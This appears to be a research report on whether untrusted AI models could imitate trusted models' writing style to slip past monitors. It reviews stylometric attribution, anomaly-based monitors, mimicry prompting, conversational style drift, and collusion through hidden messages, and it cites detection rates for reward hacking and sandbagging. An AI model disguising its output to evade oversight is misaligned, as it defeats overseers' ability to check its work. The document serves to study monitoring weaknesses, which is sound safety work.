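# Untrusted AI models that imitate the output style of trusted models

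## The worry and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, differ in their habits. For example, one model may begin most of its programs with a comment while another uses none. Over many outputs, these habits are regular enough that software can often tell which model wrote what. Researchers call them a model's fingerprint or signature. Output from one model that carries another model's signature is an imitation, whether or not anyone intended it. Imitation becomes a safety question when overseers trust one model and not another, because the untrusted model's output may then look like the trusted model's.

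A trusted model is one whose overseers are confident that it will not work against them, often because it is weaker or has been tested more. An untrusted model is usually more capable, but its overseers lack that confidence. An organisation may well run both, since the untrusted model can do work that the trusted one cannot, and the trusted one can help to check it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its research frontiers ways of using people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" to monitor "untrusted smarter systems". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a chat application with millions of users makes decisions too quickly for people to do all the checking themselves.

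A monitor is a person, program or model that examines outputs and flags some of them for a closer look. It can be as simple as a filter for unsafe text, or it can be a stack of systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a stack that starts with probes on a model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally human responders. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes language models as a common choice of monitor. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent typically reviews another.

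So the monitor is not always the weaker, better-tested model of the simple picture, and we need evidence before trusting it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators test the claim that a developer's monitors are trusted, separately from the claims that the monitors cover every internal deployment and would detect a rogue deployment. Singapore AISI counts the unverified alignment of overseer models as a core research gap.

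### Three worries that are easy to run together

One worry is that a reviewer will misidentify which model produced an output. Suppose a reviewer skims small code changes from an old, well-tested model but reads a new model's changes line by line. If the reviewer mistakes a small change by the new model for the old model's work, they will only skim it, even though the review policy itself is sound.

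Another is the lenient monitor. It may correctly identify which model wrote the text, or may not try to, but it errs in what it counts as normal. An anomaly detector is the clearest case. It compares each new output with a sample of outputs known to come from the trusted model, and flags the output if it falls too far outside that sample. Text well within the sample's range gets a low anomaly score, even if the code it contains does something harmful. When the monitor is itself a language model, nobody has written down what "normal" is, and the fear is that familiar phrasing or reasoning makes a flag less likely.

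An investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, hints that something like this happens in practice. METR was examining a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and METR had to use AI for much of the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that the reviewing model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" under review. The reviewing model was lenient, but METR did not attribute this to style, and the content of an agent's account of its own actions can also persuade a reader. Hall and Thompson also ask whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, where a shared style would be most likely to matter, but they had only begun to work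 on that question when they wrote.

The last worry is that text may look ordinary to the monitor but carry a hidden message that another model can read. This would be a means of collusion, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as secret cooperation between actors, potentially including AI agents, typically to the detriment of others. Resembling a trusted model would only help the text avoid scrutiny, and any other style that avoids scrutiny would also work. Identifying which model wrote the text does not help much either, because the monitor can still miss the message.

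### Where style matters, and where a log settles it

An operator who runs both models can identify which one wrote an output, because the operator's own software sends each request to a particular model and can record which one answered. Keeping such records is ordinary good practice. The companion report on AI agents that Singapore AISI published with its research agenda includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles. The log must be complete, and the models must not be able to alter it, which is the reason for signing logs. With such a log, mistaken origin is mostly a record-keeping problem for this operator. Even if a new model writes exactly like the old one, a reviewer can tell them apart by checking the log as well as the text.

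Many people who depend on a model's output have no log of which model produced it. A customer who pays for online access to a named model sees only the replies and has to trust the seller about which model wrote them. A maintainer of shared software receives code from strangers, some of it written by the strangers' AI agents. In both cases, style may be the only evidence available of where the output came from.

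Even with perfect logs of which model wrote what, style still matters if the monitor defines "unusual" by distance from a trusted model's output. The monitor computes the score from the text, so an untrusted model's text will not score as unusual if it is close to the reference sample. Style also matters for any judge, human or machine, that it can sway. A reviewer may know that the untrusted model wrote an answer and still read it less carefully if it looks confident, tidy and familiar than if it looks strange. In both cases, the remedy is to change what the monitor examines, because better records would not change the score or the reading.

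### Models as probability distributions

To say how alike two models are, it helps to be exact about what a language model does. It produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the request and everything written so far, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If *x* is the request and *y* a reply made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

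P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

For any given request, a model defines a probability distribution over all possible replies, and each reply is one draw from it. Two models may both be able to write the same ten-line program, but one writes it often and the other almost never. A signature consists of differences like that. Attribution, which means inferring from an output which model produced it, therefore gives probabilities, not proof. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that conclusions from identification after the fact are generally probabilistic when nobody embedded a mark in advance.

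Suppose we ask a trusted model and an untrusted model 100 times each to write a JavaScript function that returns the average of a list of numbers. The trusted model starts 70 of its answers with a comment, and the untrusted model starts 20 that way. We could try to tell their answers apart with a classifier, which is a rule or program that sorts items into categories. A very crude classifier would pass every answer that starts with a comment and flag the rest as the untrusted model's.

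| Author | Opens with a comment, so passes | No comment, so flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | 70 | 30 (false positives) |
| Untrusted model | 20 (missed cases) | 80 |

The rule is right about 150 answers in 200, an accuracy of 75%. Whether that is any good depends on the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach: 50% here, with two equally common authors, but only 5% if there were twenty. The two kinds of error deserve separate attention. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate outputs that the rule wrongly flags, is 30%. The share of the untrusted model's answers that slip through is 20%. (Liu and colleagues, who look at the matter from the side of someone claiming a model as their own, speak of false matches and false misses.)

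Accuracy can be badly misleading when one model writes more of the answers than the other. If the untrusted model writes only 10 of every 1,000 answers, the same rule flags 8 of those 10 and 297 of the trusted model's 990, so fewer than 3 in 100 flags are correct. A rule that never flagged anything would be useless but 99% accurate on this traffic. Most published accuracy figures come from experiments with equal numbers of samples from each model, so a reader who wants to know how a test would perform in deployment has to redo this calculation with realistic proportions.

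Real classifiers use far more than an opening comment. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) did something like the example on a larger scale. Twenty models each attempted 250 programming tasks ten times, producing 50,000 programs. The similarity of the programs was scored on wording, grammatical structure and the way data moves between variables. For wording, the median score was 0.29 between programs by GPT-4o and 0.01 between a program by GPT-4o and one by GPT-5. For the movement of data, the scores were 0.46 and 0.11. The best classifier identified the right model out of twenty 88.5% of the time, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports a higher accuracy, 97.56%, for telling GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o in C programs, but with only two models guessing would be right 50% of the time.

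Most classifiers produce a score and flag any case that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Hall and Thompson faced this trade-off when they tested AI auditors on records of agents at work, some of which human reviewers had marked as misbehaviour. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). Hall and Thompson judged such auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance.

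A 5% false positive rate is also high at industrial scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests. At a 5% rate, ten million innocent sessions would produce half a million false alarms. If people review the alerts, the monitor therefore needs a much lower rate, and lowering the rate makes the same monitor miss more cases.

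Imitation causes the rule to miss more of the untrusted model's answers. If the untrusted model in the example began opening 70 of its hundred answers with a comment, the rule would flag 30 answers from each model and be right half the time, no better than guessing. A better classifier would use other features, such as variable names or the handling of an empty list. How well those features distinguished the two models would depend on how much of the trusted model's signature the untrusted one had copied.

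### Imitation with and without intent

Models come to resemble each other without anyone intending it. The most obvious cause is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. They usually do this to pass on ability, but *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many of a model's quirks can pass to the new model as well. Shared training data is another cause. Tihanyi and colleagues mention a concern among researchers that models' styles may converge as more of the text and code they learn from is AI-generated.

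Distillation usually runs from a stronger model to a weaker one, the reverse of what the worry describes, but it can cause the same problem. If an organisation's trusted model is a small one distilled from the large model it does not trust, the two may write alike from the start, which would make it harder for a classifier to tell them apart.

Deliberate imitation differs from accidental likeness because the imitator may respond to the test. Liu and colleagues divide the changes that an identity test must survive into benign ones, such as distillation, further training and paraphrase, and adversarial ones, which are adaptive attempts to remove, forge or evade the signals of identity. The adversarial group includes mimicry prompting, which means instructing a model to write like another. Someone who knows which features the classifier uses can keep adjusting the output until it passes, whereas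 an accidental likeness doesn't change as researchers improve the classifier. Accuracy measured on models whose output was not disguised is therefore probably close to the best an overseer can hope for, and it is a poor estimate of worst-case accuracy.

The intent can also belong to different parties. A person may instruct a model to write like another. A company may practise substitution, which means selling access to one model but serving answers from a cheaper one under the first model's name. The company is then deceiving its customers, while the cheaper model writes as it always does. The main safety concern is that an untrusted model would adopt the style without being told to, to get past a monitor.

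Most of the available evidence comes from imitation that nobody intended, or from dishonest companies and the customers and auditors who try to catch them. It can show how much of a model's signature survives in ordinary text and how well a test holds up when somebody has a motive to beat it, but it bears only indirectly on what a model would do of its own accord. Experiments on control protocols, the procedures overseers use to decide which of an untrusted model's outputs to check and how, address that question more directly, but they form a separate literature that this report does not review.

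## What gives a model away in its text

Scholars were telling authors apart by counting words long before language models existed. In 1963, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted 70 function words (small grammatical words such as "of", "and" and "by") to attribute twelve of *The Federalist Papers* to either James Madison or Alexander Hamilton. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) cites the study as a seminal example of authorship attribution. Function words are useful because every writer needs them on any subject, so their frequencies depend more on the author than on the topic.

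*Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) follows this line of work to Burrows' Delta, a measure from 2002 that is still the standard baseline. To compute it, take a list of *n* common words and express each word's frequency in a text as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average. Then average the gaps between the two texts:

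Δ(A, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(A) − *z*ᵢ(B)|

A small Delta means that A and B use common words at similar rates. The same calculation works on text from language models. Chatbot answers also tend to have headings, bullet points and bold type, which can be counted too.

### The layers of a signature

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into four layers. The most visible is length and layout, which it measures in 25 ways, including counts of sentences, headings, bullet points and semicolons. Layout alone is often enough to identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues took answers from five 2024 chatbots and replaced all the text with a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as lists and bold type. A classifier still identified the right chatbot 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random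 guessing.

Some of the style that identifies a model comes from how somebody runs it. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, studied five commercial systems' answers about gifts, brands and company reputations. A classifier using 24 formatting statistics from the first 800 characters of each answer identified the system 95.79% of the time. But in one batch, the systems had web search on and most of the prompt templates asked for sources. When Żatuchin held that batch out of training, a classifier using the full character patterns recognised none of its 120 Grok answers, though the batch may also have come from a different version of Grok. An overseer's reference sample should therefore come from the trusted model in the same setup as the outputs under review.

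Grammar can also give a model away. Modarres and colleagues measure features such as the share of function words, pronouns and connectives, and how varied the vocabulary is. They also label each word with its part of speech and count short sequences of labels, such as determiner, adjective, noun. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) uses similar sequences because they should reflect style rather than subject matter. It also counts runs of three to five characters, which roughly match the word fragments many models use to build text.

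Word choice can also give a model away. Sun and colleagues found that in 2024 ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on", and used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other four chatbots did. Letter frequencies were almost identical across all five. Lists of characteristic words go out of date as companies release new models.

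The deepest layer is meaning, which covers what an answer includes and how much explanation it gives. To measure it, Modarres and colleagues pass each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (1,536 here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These embeddings must also reflect some formatting and punctuation, because they became worse at identifying models when the researchers removed both.

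### From word counts to a guess

A common way to turn words into a guess starts with a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in the answer at hand, and less weight the more answers it occurs in overall. In its simplest form, for a word *w* in an answer *d*:

weight(*w*, *d*) = (times *w* occurs in *d*) × ln(*N* / number of answers containing *w*)

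Suppose *N*, the number of answers in the collection, is 1,000. If "certainly" occurs in 50 of them, each use has a weight of ln(1,000/50), or about 3.0. If "based on" occurs in 200, each use has a weight of ln(1,000/200), or about 1.6. "The" occurs in all 1,000, so its weight is zero. Many programs add one to the logarithm so that very common words keep some influence, which is sensible here because function words can reveal a lot.

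Logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For example, the only candidates might be ChatGPT and Claude, with positive coefficients pointing to ChatGPT. With invented coefficients of 0.8 for "certainly" and −0.5 for "based on", an answer that uses each phrase once scores 0.8 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.6, which gives a probability of about 83% that ChatGPT wrote it. Training finds the coefficients that best fit a set of answers whose authors are known. With more than two candidates, each has its own coefficients and total. A candidate's probability is then e to the power of its total, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the candidates.

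Sun and colleagues tried a classifier of this kind on single words and pairs of words, and it picked the right chatbot out of five 85.5% of the time. They also took a neural network that already represented text well and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on this task. On the same answers, with punctuation and formatting removed, the network was right 95.1% of the time.

### What survives rewriting

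For their main test, Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained the network on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000, where it was right 97.1% of the time. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy (chance 20%) |
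|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the line of argument but keeps the vocabulary, so vocabulary alone must be enough to identify most answers. Accuracy also stays above 90% after paraphrase and translation, which replace much of the vocabulary, so other features are enough when much of the vocabulary is gone. Instructions to the models also made little difference. In a test with four smaller open models, asking for plain text without formatting lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%.

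The figures for rewritten text are somewhat inflated because each classifier had trained on thousands of answers rewritten in the same way. A reviewer who didn't know a text had been paraphrased, or who had no examples from the same paraphraser, would probably do worse.

Modarres and colleagues set a harder test with newer models. They gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, so randomly guessing which model wrote an answer would be right 12.5% of the time. To remove surface cues, they cut the first and last words of each answer (15 at each end for most answers) and deleted formatting, capital letters and punctuation. In the harshest condition, GPT-4o mini first paraphrased the whole answer.

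| Evidence used | Raw text | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased, then surface cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | 52.4% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| Words and character sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| Embeddings | 66.0% | 50.9% | 41.9% |
| All four together | 81.4% | 67.0% | 55.9% |

Word choice is the most informative layer for identifying a model, even after a paraphrase. On raw text, adding the other three layers gains only about one percentage point. Layout is the most fragile of the four.

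An accuracy of 55.9% is more than four times chance, which is strong evidence that a signature survives. But the classifier is still wrong about 44 answers in every 100, so it would be a poor basis for deciding what to do with any one of them. With paraphrase alone, without the removal of surface cues, accuracy was 71.9%, well below the 91.4% that Sun and colleagues reported. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the amount of training data is probably part of it. Modarres and colleagues had about 640 training answers per model, while Sun and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising until they had about 10,000.

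### Short texts and close relatives

Both groups found that more text helps. In the harshest condition, Modarres and colleagues could attribute about 22% of 50-word extracts from the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% of those from the end, compared with about 50% of the same answers in full. The opening is far more useful in unaltered text. Sun and colleagues reached around 50% accuracy from the first token alone, because chatbots tend to begin in characteristic ways, and they gained little from using more than about 256 tokens. Trimming and paraphrasing presumably remove those openings, which would explain why extracts from the end were easier to attribute in the rewritten texts.

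How easily a model can be identified depends as much on which models it is being compared with as on the length of the text. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, and its accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the two middle sizes alone it was 63.1%, against 50% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues ran similar tests on pairs of related models, and accuracy varied widely. It was 61.4% for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 82.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small. Paraphrasing and removing surface cues lowered accuracy on the Llama pair to 54.7%, barely better than guessing. Related models don't always write alike, though, and even distilled models can be easy to tell from the models they were distilled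 from.

In a more controlled experiment, Modarres and colleagues trained a small add-on that improves a base model at mathematics, then applied it at strengths from 5% to 100%. The stronger the add-on, the easier it was to tell the adapted model from the original. Versions at neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the classifier stayed close to chance on most such pairs. A model's signature can evidently change a lot through steps that are each too small to notice. Changing only how the software draws tokens from a model's probabilities has little effect. Sun and colleagues could tell two sampling methods apart at most 59.6% of the time.

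Because these results are uneven, an organisation whose trusted model is an older or smaller relative of the untrusted one cannot infer much from 97% accuracy on five rival chatbots. Its overseers would have to measure how well a classifier separates their own two models.

### Tasks that leave little choice

The kind of task affected attribution accuracy the most. Modarres and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol draft 40 prompts for each of five kinds of task, checked the prompts by hand, and then used a classifier they had trained on other sets of prompts. With all four layers of evidence, the classifier correctly attributed 95.3% of the answers that argued a case or gave advice, 87.8% of the stories and 84.7% of the explanations. Accuracy dropped to 39.4% for combining four supplied notes into one text and 35.9% for rewriting a supplied passage.

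The formula for the probability of a reply helps to explain the drop. One can compare two models as possible authors of a text by dividing the probability that the first gives it by the probability that the second gives it. Each probability is a product over tokens, so the ratio is also a product, with one factor per token. If the first model gives the next word of a story a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.2, that word triples the odds in favour of the first model. But if both are rewriting a passage about a treaty and have reached the name of the city where the parties signed it, both give the name a probability near 1. The factor is then close to 1, and the word is almost no evidence of which model wrote the text. A rewriting task has many such words because the source fixes the facts, the order and many of the terms, which leaves few places where the models' habits affect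 the choice of word.

Recognition rates differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Some models keep a recognisable style even on a tightly constrained task. When the task was to combine notes, the classifier recognised all 40 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 of the 40 by Llama 4 Maverick, but only about a fifth of those by the other six models.

Modarres and colleagues also recovered part of the missing signal by averaging the embeddings of all eight models' answers to the same prompt and subtracting that average from each answer's embedding. This removes what the answers share because of the task. With embeddings alone, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 48.8% on rewriting and from 26.3% to 53.1% on combining notes. The method needs an answer from every candidate model to every prompt, so it can't be applied to a text found on its own. An operator who runs all the candidates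 could use it, at extra expense.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) draws the same contrast in its title. The contrast matters for coding agents because much of their work is small changes to files someone else wrote, where the names and layout are already settled. The high accuracies for JavaScript and C came from whole programs, and I don't expect them to hold for a three-line fix.

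### Naming the lab without a list

All the classifiers described so far were trained on samples from each model and chose from a fixed list. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 labs write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed each text to five leading models and asked which model had written it. The five had no list of candidates, writing samples or web access, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training.

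| Model making the guess | Right lab, all texts | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from the other eight | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

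The near-perfect scores in the third column don't account for how often each model gives those answers. Fable 5.2 recognised almost every text from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also attributed many other texts to them, including texts from several open models that it took for Claude or GPT. It was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI.

Exact versions were far harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The models that guessed best usually named an older model from the same lab. Desai and colleagues link this to release dates, since a newer model's writing has had less time to get into other models' training data. The lab's general style is easier to recognize, and Opus 5.5 could usually name the lab even for two models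 released after it.

The guessers also had to give reasons, and the three best largely agreed. They described GPT as hedging its claims, pointing out gaps in the evidence and favouring aphorisms. They said Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly. They associated Gemini with piled-up adjectives, clichés and invented quotations. They also noticed punctuation habits, such as GPT omitting the comma before the "and" in a list, Claude putting spaces around dashes and Gemini mixing curly and straight quotation marks.

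A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but there is some independent evidence that each lab's models share a house style. Desai and colleagues computed Burrows' Delta, a measure of stylistic difference, from the 150 most common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. In stories, news and opinion pieces alike, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab.

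A reviewing model with no samples to compare may correctly identify the lab behind a text but name the lab's old model instead of its new one, even though the new model did not try to imitate the old one. This is a problem for an overseer who trusts only the old model.

### When the author is in disguise

None of the models in these experiments was trying to imitate another. Paraphrasing comes closest, but it only weakens a model's stylistic signature, whereas an imitator would replace its own signature with the trusted model's. Paraphrased text tends to produce an uncertain guess from the classifier, but a good imitation could lead it to identify the trusted model as the source with high confidence.

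The coefficients of a logistic regression show which phrases most strongly indicate each author. Sun and colleagues used them to list each chatbot's characteristic phrases. Anyone who wanted to sound like a particular chatbot could use its list as a style guide.

Another difficulty is that a classifier with a fixed list of candidates must choose one of them even if none wrote the text. An overseer usually wants to know whether the trusted model wrote a given output. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* calls this authorship verification and treats it as a separate task from attribution. According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, word frequencies alone are not enough when the author is not on the list, the genre changes or the text is very short.

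Suppose an overseer trusted Anthropic's models and accepted every text that Fable 5.2 attributed to Anthropic. Going by the results of Desai and colleagues, about half of the accepted texts would come from other labs' models, which nobody had asked to write like Claude. The proportion would change with a different mix of authors, but a test that wrongly accepts so many texts without any deliberate imitation is unlikely to stop a model that is trying to imitate Claude.

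An untrusted model that copied only the trusted model's headings and frequent phrases would risk detection, because its other words and its choice of content would still differ. In long, open-ended answers, a classifier trained on samples from both models would have a fair chance of detecting the imitation, and a better chance if the samples included earlier attempts at it. In a short edit or a tightly specified rewrite, the two models' outputs may be so similar that the untrusted model has nothing to disguise.

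## How one model takes on another's style

To pass for another model, a model has to lose its own habits and acquire the other's. Losing habits is much easier than acquiring a chosen new set. Researchers have measured four ways a model's output can take on another style: someone can ask the model to write in that style, the model can drift into the style of a conversation that another model began, another model can rewrite its text, or developers can train it on the imitated model's outputs.

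### Imitation on request

The easiest method is to give the model a few writing samples and ask it to write like them. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested this in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* with six models available in January 2026. The models tried to imitate people who had reviewed products on Amazon, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well one model can copy another.

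They started with 2,144 reviewers and chose the 100 whose reviews were most alike in style. For each imitation, a model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one of 600 to 900 words, about a kind of product that the three did not cover. Half of the prompts contained little more than these instructions. The other half also included instructions to match the person's sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone without copying any sentences or phrases. Each model produced 400 imitations.

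To score them, Gupta and Ishihara used an embedding model built to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same person. They then measured the cosine distance between two lists *a* and *b*:

d(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. Two real reviews by one person were 0.20 apart on average, and two reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation passed if its distance from the person's real reviews was less than 0.265, the cut-off that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

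| Model | Mean distance, short prompt | Mean distance, detailed prompt | Imitations that passed | Sentences copied exactly, short / detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0% | 34 / 47 |
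| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |

GPT 5.2 Pro, GPT 5.2, DeepSeek and Grok all ended up further from their targets than two unrelated reviewers usually are from each other. Gupta and Ishihara rank GPT 5.2 Pro third and GPT 5.2 fourth, but averaging each model's two distances puts GPT 5.2 ahead. The detailed prompt made little difference, except to Grok, which did much worse with it.

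Gemini's lead comes largely from copying. With the short prompt, its 200 imitations contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. By comparison, only 58 sentences appeared in both halves of the reviewers' own reviews. Gemini also reused a reviewer's sentence about the hard part being to convince Fitbit to implement something, replacing "Fitbit" with "the developers". The detailed prompt forbade reusing sentences, but the number of exact matches fell only to 690. Claude Opus copied sentences much less often than the reviewers repeated their own, so its 2.5% is a better guide to what a model could achieve by imitating style alone. A search for shared sentences would expose imitations like Gemini's, even if they scored well on style.

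Reviewers who wrote consistently were the easiest to imitate. For each person, Gupta and Ishihara measured how far apart the six sample reviews were and how far the imitations were from them. The two distances had a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude Opus and around 0.4 for Grok and the two GPT models. The correlation was not statistically significant for DeepSeek. Some of this correlation may come from the measure itself, since an outside text tends to be further, on average, from a scattered set of reviews than from a tight one. People with unusual styles were not reliably harder or easier to imitate.

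If that result carries over to models, consistent behavior would make a model easier to imitate, even though it may be part of why overseers trust the model. A very distinctive style would do little to prevent imitation.

The models' own styles were still detectable, even though all six were imitating the same 100 people. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to identify the source of a text, which could be a person or any of the six models. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. They did worst on Gemini, recognising fewer than 74% of its texts and most often mistaking the rest for human writing, as one might expect given how many human sentences those texts contained.

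This was a fairly mild test, with only three samples per imitation and no chance to revise. Earlier results vary a lot with effort. Gupta and Ishihara cite one study in which prompting GPT-4o failed to defeat established authorship tests, and another in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time. A model imitating a popular chatbot may also have been trained on far more of its target's writing than three reviews.

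### Drift within a conversation

A model can also pick up another model's style without being asked to, because the shared conversation it continues includes the other model's answers. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) measured the size of this effect when one model takes over from another.

Tian was studying model substitution by companies that resell access to AI models, particularly those that switch to a cheaper model partway through a conversation. To simulate this, Tian built eight-turn conversations from 200 opening requests in real chat logs. Another model wrote the user's later messages in advance, so they did not depend on the answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first four turns, and a substitute answered the rest.

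A classifier trained on ordinary conversations then judged whether the fifth answer came from the original model. Tian set its threshold to flag about 5% of the original model's answers, but the actual rate was slightly higher. The table gives the share of the substitute's answers that the classifier flagged, first when the substitute had handled the whole conversation and then when it had taken over from the original model. For the last column, Tian retrained the classifier with examples of takeovers.

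| Original model | Substitute | Own conversation | After takeover | After takeover, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% | 96% |
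| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% | 57% |

The effect was large for Sonnet and mostly small for Sol, but it also depended on the classifier. A simpler classifier based on words and character sequences detected DeepSeek replacing Sol 83% of the time in DeepSeek's own conversations but only 43% of the time after a takeover. Retraining helped most when the classifier had learned to recognise the substitute model. It had not learned to recognise MiniMax, and retraining did not improve detection when MiniMax replaced Sonnet. An operator who runs both a trusted and an untrusted model has an advantage over a reseller's customer, because the operator knows which model to train the classifier on. Even so, the retrained classifier missed more than a third of Haiku's answers.

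Tian measured the drift in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the original model. Across ten pairs of models, taking over a conversation raised the logit by an average of 6.5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700. An increase of that size would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 6%, so the substitute could still be easy to detect. The open models that Tian ran locally had a usual style very different from the original model's, which explains why they could drift a long way and still be detectable 96% of the time.

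#### What the substitute picks up

The drift could have come from the content of the earlier answers, from copied phrases or from style. To find out which, Tian kept the fifth request the same and changed only the earlier answers. When another model paraphrased them, the drift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3 logits, depending on the paraphrasing model. The paraphrases kept most of the content, so content alone cannot explain the drift.

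In the most informative test, a third model rewrote the earlier answers in its own style, and the substitute's answer then moved towards that model by about 2 logits. Two people who checked a sample of the rewrites found that some had lost important content, and when Tian applied a stricter filter, the shift fell to 1.1 logits. The effect is modest but hard to explain without style.

Copying did not cause the drift either. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's answers also appeared earlier in the conversation, and masking them did not change the drift.

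Visible formatting accounted for part of the drift. When Tian removed headings, bold type and similar markup from the earlier answers, the drift fell by 63% for substitutes from the same company as the original model, but by only 23% for the local open models. This may be because models from the same company already choose words in similar ways, so formatting makes up more of the remaining difference.

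#### How long it lasts and which models drift

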